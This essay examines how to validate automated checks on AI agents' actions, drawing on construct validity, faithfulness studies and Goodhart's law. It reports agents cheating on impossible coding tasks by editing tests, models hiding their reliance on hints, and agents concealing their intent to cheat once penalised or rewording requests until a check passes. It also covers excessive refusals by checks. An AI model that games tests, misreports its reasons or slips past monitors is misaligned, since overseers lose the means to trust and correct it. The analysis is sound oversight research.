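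A reviewer needs to know whether the agent ran a test as an experiment or to verify its work. A failed test is ordinary progress during an experiment, but during verification it means the work isn't finished. Both may affect the files identically, so step 4 can't catch an agent that mislabels one as the other. The order of the journal entries helps somewhat, because it shows whether the agent edited the program after its last "verify". If it did, nothing in the journal confirms the final version.

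### Forty-nine runs that cheated

Bobadilla and colleagues tested the design on ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating. Suppose the instructions ask for a function that adds two numbers, but a test passes only if the function returns 5 for 2 and 2. An agent could cheat by editing the test or writing a special case for those two numbers, but an honest agent would report the contradiction.

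Two open-weight models produced 49 cheating runs, and the journal exposed 90% of them. Bobadilla and colleagues credit this to requiring the agents to say why they act. But the journal holds the recorded effects as well as the stated reasons, so the 90% figure measures both together.

Comparing effects with declarations catches cheating only when the declaration is false. An agent that cheats by editing a test and declares "change-state" has described its act correctly, because it did change a file. To catch this kind of cheating, someone has to read the agent's reason, and the reason has to be candid. The 90% figure comes only from runs that cheated, so it doesn't measure how often a reader would suspect an honest agent.

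Bobadilla and colleagues ran no comparison without declarations, so we don't know how much declarations reduce task success. ImpossibleBench couldn't have measured this, since no honest agent passes it. Related experiments had mixed results. *Think-Augmented Function Calling* (2026) added a reasoning field to each tool call and reports better accuracy on the tool-use benchmark ToolBench. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) made models reason about whether they needed a tool before calling one. With a small Qwen model, this cut needless calls on easy tasks, but on hard tasks accuracy fell along with the number of calls. Neither experiment required the agent to declare a type of act.

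### Do stated reasons reflect what drives the answer?

Researchers call a model's reasoning faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. They usually test this by adding a hint to a question. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it. In 10,276 cases with a written hint, the model switched to the hinted answer. Young then used another model to judge whether the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint.

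Models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of this variation. Models acknowledged 79.4% of the hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5% of those presented as the model's own earlier answer.

These rates depend heavily on the method. Chen and colleagues (2025) found 39% for DeepSeek-R1, while Young found 74.8% with more explicit hints and a broader criterion. A companion study, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 cases and got 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%. For one model, Qwen3.5-27B, two of the classifiers differed by 30.6 percentage points. A designer shouldn't treat any of these figures as the error rate of a check.

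Where the model writes its reasons also matters. In a rougher count based on keywords, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the models' thinking text but only 28.6% of their answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgment, but a short answer leaves out most of the thinking anyway. A reason attached to a tool call is also short and comes after the thinking, so it may omit as much.

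*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the whole method, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A juror persuaded mainly by a fingerprint, and slightly by the prosecutor's confident manner, may mention only the fingerprint. Her account is incomplete, but the reason she gives did persuade her. This is a good objection to calling every omission a fabrication. Omissions still matter to someone who reads reasons to stop bad acts, though, because the influence the agent leaves out may be the reason to block the act.

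Other experiments intervene on the reasoning, much as McCain's account would suggest. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers took the beginning of an agent's reasoning about one move in a grid world, inserted it into another decision and forced the agent to act. The agent's actions followed the inserted text. So written reasoning can drive what an agent does, at least when the agent has to act on it at once, but this doesn't show that it usually does. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites evidence that models settle on answers before they write the reasoning, and that training them only for correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without lowering accuracy.

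### From the reasons to the decision

Even when an agent's reasons are sound, its decision may not follow from them. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, separated two questions about agents that played poker: whether the stated decision followed from the reasoning, and whether the act matched the stated decision. When agents put the decision in a labelled field, the act contradicted it in only 0.7% to 1.8% of cases, depending on the model. A program that searched ordinary prose for the decision reported contradictions in 22% to 26% of cases, mostly because it mistook options that the agent had mentioned and rejected for the decision.

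The first step was worse. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 estimated a 42% chance of winning and calculated that it needed 16.7% to continue. It correctly stated that it should raise if the first number exceeded the second by more than 5 points, but then decided only to call because the hand seemed marginal. Of the 218 errors of this kind, 217 were too cautious. Telling the agent to apply the rule mechanically cut these errors from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%.

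A harness could catch such errors before the agent acts. If the agent puts its estimates, its rule and its decision in separate fields, ordinary code can check whether the decision follows from the other two. This is stricter than checking for a type and a sentence, but it still can't show whether the rule produced the decision or the agent chose first and filled in the fields to match.

The stated reason can also be wrong about the world. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had language models tune compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine instructions. The models' success exceeded the accuracy of their explanations by 31 percentage points. When the models adjusted the settings of a learning program, whose workings were easier to observe, the accuracy of their explanations exceeded their success by 30 points. These gaps concern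 the explanations' correctness, and an agent can sincerely act on an incorrect explanation. Chacón Sartori therefore asks for a proper basing relation as well as a coherent and accurate explanation.

### When the real reason matters

Suppose the assistant wants to delete the folder "drafts-old" and gives as its reason that a full listing, including hidden files, shows the folder is empty. The harness can check the listing to confirm that this reason is true and supports the deletion. But the assistant may still have chosen to delete the folder because its name ends in "-old".

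That makes little difference for this deletion, because a harness that confirms the listing every time will stop the assistant from deleting a full folder, whatever prompted the attempt. The real reason matters more when the harness can't confirm the stated one, or when the agent can find an acceptable reason for whatever it already intended to do. Suppose an agent deletes failing tests and declares each time that the test duplicates another. Every declaration may be true, but if the agent keeps duplicate tests that pass, duplication isn't the reason it deletes tests, and a reader couldn't tell this from any single journal entry.

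To find out whether an agent's stated reason is the real one, someone has to change the situation and see whether the behaviour changes. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) does this for tool calls by asking the same question with and without an irrelevant cue, such as the header of a programming notebook. If the header makes the model call a tool more often on questions that don't need one, the header is causing the extra calls, whatever reason the model gives. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) judges explanations by whether they help an observer predict what a model will do when its input changes, and points out that anyone with access to the model could run the changed case instead. For the agent above, a tester could plant a duplicate that passes and see whether the agent deletes it. Such tests require extra runs, and they are better at showing a tendency than at showing why the agent made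 one particular deletion.

### Reasons that others can check

A defender of declarations can reply that people face the same uncertainty about each other. Nobody can observe what moved a judge to her verdict, but courts still require written reasons because others can compare them with the evidence, appeal against them and hold her to them in the next case. *What the Basing Relation can Teach Us About the Theory of Justification* gives this reply some support. It rejects the common view that the activity of justifying a belief has no bearing on whether the belief is justified. It also ties basing to the commitments a person takes on, so on its account stating a reason does more than report a hidden cause.

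The people who deploy an agent have to answer for its commitments, because a program can't do so as a judge can. A journal helps them because the agent records its reason for each command before the command runs and can't adjust it to fit the result. In an early trial of the design, an agent wrote that a summary should count four customers, when the instructions implied seven. Anyone reading that entry could have corrected the mistake before the run ended, whether or not the belief drove the agent's next command.

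This benefit depends on the agents staying candid. Young reports that when Chen and colleagues' training led models to exploit hints for reward, the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. If a developer also penalised every confession in the journal, an agent could avoid the penalty by cheating less or by writing blander reasons, and a reader couldn't tell from the journal alone which it had learned.

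## How to test whether a check still measures justification

The harness that Bobadilla and colleagues built rejects any command whose stated reason is shorter than 20 characters. An agent that writes "This is needed here." passes with exactly 20. The rule is easy to compute, but passing it is weak evidence that the agent had a good reason. Every check replaces justification with something a program can compute, and a designer needs to know how closely the two match. Psychologists call this match construct validity.

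### Validating a measure that has no yardstick

Some tests are easy to validate. An employer can check whether a test with wooden blocks predicts job performance by hiring the applicants and seeing how they do. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) deals with tests that have no outcome like this to compare scores with, such as a test of how prone people are to anxiety. Psychologists have to work out what pattern the scores should show if the test does measure anxiety, then check whether they show it.

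Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure anxiety, but it might also measure academic ambition. Other results favour anxiety. The scores correlate with how tense a student's friends think he is, and people diagnosed with anxiety have the highest average. The scores have almost no correlation with social class or career aims, although we would expect one if the test measured ambition. Cronbach and Meehl call the whole system of expected relationships a nomological network.

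A measure can also become more trustworthy than the standard it was first judged against. People first accepted thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with what felt hot or cold. The readings proved more consistent than the feelings, so we now trust the thermometer when the two disagree.

Justification has no definitive measure, because a bad outcome, such as a lost file, doesn't show that the agent's evidence was poor. Human reviewers can judge whether the evidence was good enough, but they also make mistakes, so their judgment is one more measure to compare with the others.

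Messick (1995) argues in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* that validity is a property of how people interpret and use a score, not of the test itself. A check that works well for moving folders to the recycle bin therefore needs new evidence before a designer uses it for permanent erasure. The two main threats Messick names are that a test may leave out part of the concept, and that its scores may depend on something irrelevant, as when a history test in difficult English marks poor readers too low. The 20-character rule has both faults, since it ignores whether the reason is good and rewards longer sentences.

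Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, complains that few psychologists follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. AI researchers have recently taken up construct validity too. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviews 445 conference articles to see how language-model benchmarks handle it, and offers a checklist for new benchmarks. A designer can sort the evidence for any check by kind, as Vardi and Sedoc did for their certificate.

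### Four kinds of evidence

**Content.** *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) asks whether an evaluation covers a whole concept or only the part that is easy to measure. A check's designer can list the ways a claim may lack support, such as missing evidence, an outdated source or an unanswered objection, and see which of them could change the verdict. The designer also has to make sure the check receives the relevant evidence.

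In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran 2,160 simulated conversations between customers and an airline's or shop's agent on tau2-bench, a later version of tau-bench. In 11.1% of the 540 conversations without any check, the agents changed the database when they should have left it alone. Im then added a language model that verified each change beforehand, a chance for the agent to correct rejected changes, and a rule that ended the conversation if the correction failed. These additions did not significantly reduce the forbidden changes.

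In the shop, the full set of safeguards seemed to make results worse, although this could have been chance. Im traced two of the failures and found that the verifier received at most the first 800 characters of each message. In one case, the order's status began at character 950, and the verifier rejected a legitimate change five times, mostly on the ground that nobody had confirmed the status. About 59% of the shop's tool results were longer than 800 characters, compared with 28% of the airline's. The verdict could therefore depend on a record's length, which is irrelevant in Messick's sense. Im did not measure how much of the overall result this fault explains.

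**Known groups.** Cronbach and Meehl mention a test of attitudes to the church, which its designers validated by showing that churchgoers and non-churchgoers scored differently. They expected only a rough match, because some people go to church without liking it. Reviewers can test a check in the same way by sorting acts into justified and unjustified before it runs. The check should then stop far more of the unjustified acts than of the justified ones.

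Im and a colleague labelled 120 of the conversations without seeing any automatic verdict. In 11 of them, the agent had made a change that it should have withheld. As judges of the transcripts, GPT-4.1 mini passed all 11, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, passed 6. When Im also gave Sol the company's policy, it caught all 11, but it failed 40 of the 55 conversations that the reviewers considered correct in every respect. Testing it only on the bad conversations would have missed those false alarms.

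Even after meeting to settle on criteria, the reviewers agreed in only 74% of conversations on whether the agent had complied with the policy. A rule that always answered "compliant" matched their final labels at least as well as any of the four automatic methods that Im compared. When people can't agree on which group a case belongs to, we learn little about the check from the comparison.

**Relation to other measures.** Two checks that both measure whether a claim has enough support should mostly agree, even if they work differently. Running one check twice can't replace this comparison, because a check can be consistent and still wrong. The GPT-4.1 mini judge gave the same verdict both times in 98.2% of Im's conversations, but it agreed with the benchmark's own scoring, which compares the final database with the correct one, in only 56.2%.

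Disagreement between two measures doesn't by itself show which one is wrong, and the concept may also be unclear. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compares how 56 benchmarks rank 53 models and finds that benchmarks for the same safety concept often rank them quite differently. The benchmarks' developers may have meant different things by the same word. Similarly, two checks named "sufficient evidence" might disagree because one tests whether the agent cited a source and the other tests whether the source settles the claim.

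**Difference from other measures.** A check may also measure something other than justification. BBQ-accuracy is a benchmark score meant to measure social bias, but Desai and colleagues found that it ranks models more like the reasoning benchmarks do than like the other bias benchmarks do. In some cases, benchmarks with the same format resembled each other more than benchmarks for the same concept did. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) therefore grades studies partly on whether they rule out simpler explanations, such as memorised answers.

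A check's verdicts might depend on how fluently the agent writes or how polite the conversation is, rather than on the evidence. To find out, a tester can change the wording and keep the evidence the same, which should not affect the verdict. The tester can then keep the wording the same and remove a piece of necessary evidence, which should change the verdict.

### Six hard cases

Good evidence, true claims and good outcomes usually occur together in everyday cases, so a check can do well by tracking any one of them. The following cases separate the three.

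| Case | Example | Right answer | What a wrong answer suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justified but false | A fresh, complete listing shows an empty folder, but an undetected disk fault hides a file | Permit | The check demands certainty |
| True by luck | The assistant guesses from the folder's name that it is empty, and it is | Gather more | The designer tuned the check to outcomes |
| Purely statistical support | 99.9% of "-old" folders are empty, and the assistant hasn't opened this one | Disputed | – |
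| Shared error | Three predictors agree that the folder is empty, but the log shows that all three used one hour-old listing | Gather more | The check counts one source three times |
| Generated text presented as observation | A tool returns "The folder is empty", but the tool's record shows that a language model wrote this without a listing | Gather more | The check trusts anything that comes from a tool |
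| A fact that changed | The listing was empty at 9:00, a colleague saved a file at 9:05, and the assistant is about to delete the folder at 9:10 | List the folder again | The check's permission never expires |

Each case needs a partner that looks similar but has the opposite correct answer. For the generated text, the partner could be a real listing that returns the same words. Without these partners, a check that blocked every action would get at least four of the six cases right.

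The lucky guess differs from a Gettier case, such as the hacked railway timetable, where the evidence was good and a check should permit the act. Lockeans and their critics disagree about the statistical case, so the designer has to choose an answer before running the test. Otherwise the designer would be tempted to accept whatever result the check gives.

In the last case, the check was right when it ran at 9:00, and the fault was using its permission ten minutes later. Testers will miss this fault if they run the deletion immediately after the check, without the delay that occurs in real use.

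### One cancellation and eight checks

Suppose a user asks an agent to cancel Sophia Silva's reservation. Two reservations match, but the search returns only the first and gives no sign of the other, so the agent assumes there is only one. The verdicts below are untested predictions based on how each check works.

| What the check requires | What it computes here | Likely verdict | What would have to be added |
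|---|---|---|---|
| A high enough probability | How likely it is that only one reservation fits | Permit, if shared names are rare enough | A count of matches, or the share of searches that hide one |
| Evidence that settles the claim | Whether the claim is true in every state that fits the search result | Gather more, if the designer listed hidden matches as possible; otherwise permit | A search that returns every match |
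| Evidence from observation | Whether the result came from a tool that observes | Permit, because the search reads a database | A label stating that the tool can show that a match exists but not that it is the only one |
| A recommendation that survives changes of context | Whether the model still recommends cancelling when the situation varies | Permit, unless one of the variations includes a second reservation | Such a variation, followed by a real search for a second match |
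| Agreement between predictors | Whether giving the predictors different weights changes the decision | Permit, because all of them use the same search | A predictor with access to the full records |
| No standing objection | Whether any stored information defeats the claim | Permit, because the agent has found no objection | A rule that a search limited to one result can't show that there is only one match |
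| Approval by the agent's self-assessment | Whether the agent rejects its own reasoning | Permit, because the reasoning looks normal | The tool's limits, and a record of past cancellations that went wrong |
| A stated reason | Whether the agent gave a type and a reason | Permit, for "change-state" and "Cancel her only reservation, as she asked" | A field for the evidence behind "only", which code compares with a full count |

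Even the second check would give the same verdict if there were only one reservation, because the search would return the same result. Most of the additions therefore either give the agent access to the missing record or warn it about the tool.

An agent can sometimes produce such a warning itself by probing, in the sense of Liu and colleagues. Here it could search for a customer it knows has two reservations. If the search returns only one, the agent learns that the search omits matches, and it can ask the user for the flight's date before cancelling anything.

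The permits in the table are false permits only if the agent lacked good reason to believe its claim. If the tool's description says that it returns only the first match, the claim is unjustified, and the check is wrong to let the agent cancel. If the description says that it returns a complete list, the claim is justified but false, and the error is in the tool. A tester who counted both permits as errors would be grading the check on the outcome rather than on whether the claim was justified.

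Im also tried a simple rule that compares whether the task called for a change with whether the agent made one. It caught all 11 forbidden changes without using a language model. But it would pass the wrong cancellation for Sophia Silva, because the task did call for a cancellation. The rule missed 29 of the 53 conversations in which reviewers found that the agent made the wrong decision about changing the database. In 25 of those 29, the agent made an expected change with the wrong content or at the wrong time.

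### Why most refusals can be wrong

Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 acts, of which 200 rest on unjustified claims. These numbers are invented. A check stops 90% of the 200 and 5% of the rest:

| | Unjustified | Justified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| Permitted | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |

Only 180 of the 670 refusals are right, or about 27%. The percentage is low because justified acts are 49 times as common as unjustified ones, not because the check is bad. Even a small share of the justified acts outnumbers all the acts the check should stop. On a test set with equal numbers of each, nearly 95% of the same check's refusals would be right, and if a designer reports only that figure, users will be surprised by how many refusals are wrong.

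Overall accuracy is misleading too. The check is right about 9,490 acts, or 94.9%, while a program that permitted everything would be right about 98%. But the check reduces the number of unjustified acts that go through from 200 to 20. If each refusal takes a minute of the user's time, the 670 refusals take 670 minutes and prevent 180 unjustified acts. The check is worth having if an unjustified act loses the user more than about 3.7 minutes on average, including those that turn out fine. This assumes that users consider each refusal. If they learn that three in four are needless and start to override them all, the check will no longer prevent any unjustified acts.

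Tests that contain mostly bad cases can instead reward a check for refusing everything. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found that on R-Judge, a benchmark of agent safety, a rule that labels everything unsafe beats five of the tested systems. It advises against relying on the F1 score alone when correct permits matter. F1 combines the share of refusals that are right with the share of bad acts stopped, and it ignores correct permits. If 60 of 100 test cases are bad, refusing all 100 gives an F1 of 0.75, while a check that stops 36 of the bad cases and only 4 of the 40 good ones gets 0.72. Publishing all four numbers, as in the table above, avoids this problem.

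The 20 false permits are the hardest to count. A reviewer who reads 500 randomly chosen permitted acts will find about one false permit on average. Planting hard cases gives a better estimate of how often the check misses each kind of problem, but it doesn't show how common each kind is in real use.

### When passing the check becomes the goal

These error rates describe the agent that the tester studied. They may no longer hold once developers train agents to pass the check or keep whichever version passes most often. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. The law comes from the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that statistical regularities tend to break down when policymakers use them for control.

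Suppose a developer rewards the agent from the last example for passing the check. In 100 of the 180 cases that the check used to stop, the agent learns to gather proper evidence first. In the other 80, it learns to describe poor evidence in a way that passes. The agent has improved, because it now proposes 100 unjustified acts instead of 200. But the check now permits all 100, up from 20, so the share of unjustified acts that the check stops has fallen from 90% to zero. The developer sees only fewer refusals.

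Even without training, an agent can also get an unjustified request past a check by rewording it and trying again. If each wording has an independent 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 wordings passes is about 88%. A designer can prevent this by allowing another attempt only when the agent has new evidence.

Cronbach and Meehl discuss the same problem with coaching. A test still measures thinking if coaching improves a pupil's thinking at school as well as the score, but it has poor validity if only the score goes up. After training an agent, a developer can likewise test it on hard cases kept out of training and have people review a sample of the acts the check permitted. If the agent passes the check more often but does no better on the hard cases or in the review, it has probably learned to satisfy the check without being better justified.

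Coding agents have cheated on impossible tasks, and models have given themselves higher grades without becoming more accurate, which suggests that this is a real risk. Penalising models for writing down an intention to cheat has sometimes led them to hide the intention and keep cheating. These experiments don't show how quickly any of the eight checks would lose its value. The speed probably varies between checks, because an agent can easily learn to write a better reason, but no reason will get it past a tool that won't open an account without the right street name.

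### Passing checks and being responsible

*Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* (Fleig-Goldstein, 2026) argues that conforming to a norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for responsibility. It can't be necessary, because we hold people responsible for breaking norms, as when a driver runs a red light. And an agent that never violated a norm might still not be responsible for its behaviour, because the behaviour must also be connected to the agent in the right way. Philosophers disagree about what that connection is, and Fleig-Goldstein thinks it is commitment to the norm.

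People who are committed to a norm are prepared to criticise themselves when they fall short, accept criticism from others, and try to do better. They may deserve praise for complying and blame for failing to. A system without this commitment merely conforms to the norm when it complies. When it fails, it is incompetent, and we should repair it rather than condemn it.

An agent that only passes checks merely conforms to them. When a check stops it, the agent has no tendency to ask whether its evidence was poor, and it may just look for a version that passes. This matters most in situations that no check covers, because a record of passing gives little reason to expect the agent to behave well there.

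Fleig-Goldstein doubts that researchers will soon be able to find commitments by looking inside a model, and proposes a behavioural sign. When a committed agent's internal limits change, it should adapt how it thinks so that it still does as well as its resources allow. Suppose an agent that normally reads all matching reservations at once loses most of its working memory. If it is committed to acting on good evidence, it might compare the reservations one by one or ask the user, but if it aims only to pass the check, it might read one reservation and write an acceptable reason.

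A designer could learn something from such a test that the check's error rates don't show. But passing it may not make an agent responsible. A chess program might change its method of search when its memory shrinks and still play as well as it could, but few people would call it responsible for its moves. Fleig-Goldstein accepts that a theory of responsibility must also specify which limitations excuse a failure.

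Conformity is valuable to the person whose flight is at stake whether or not the agent is responsible for what it does, just as people want locks that work even though a lock isn't responsible for anything. If a check lets the agent cancel the wrong reservation, the airline can't blame an agent that met every requirement the airline set.
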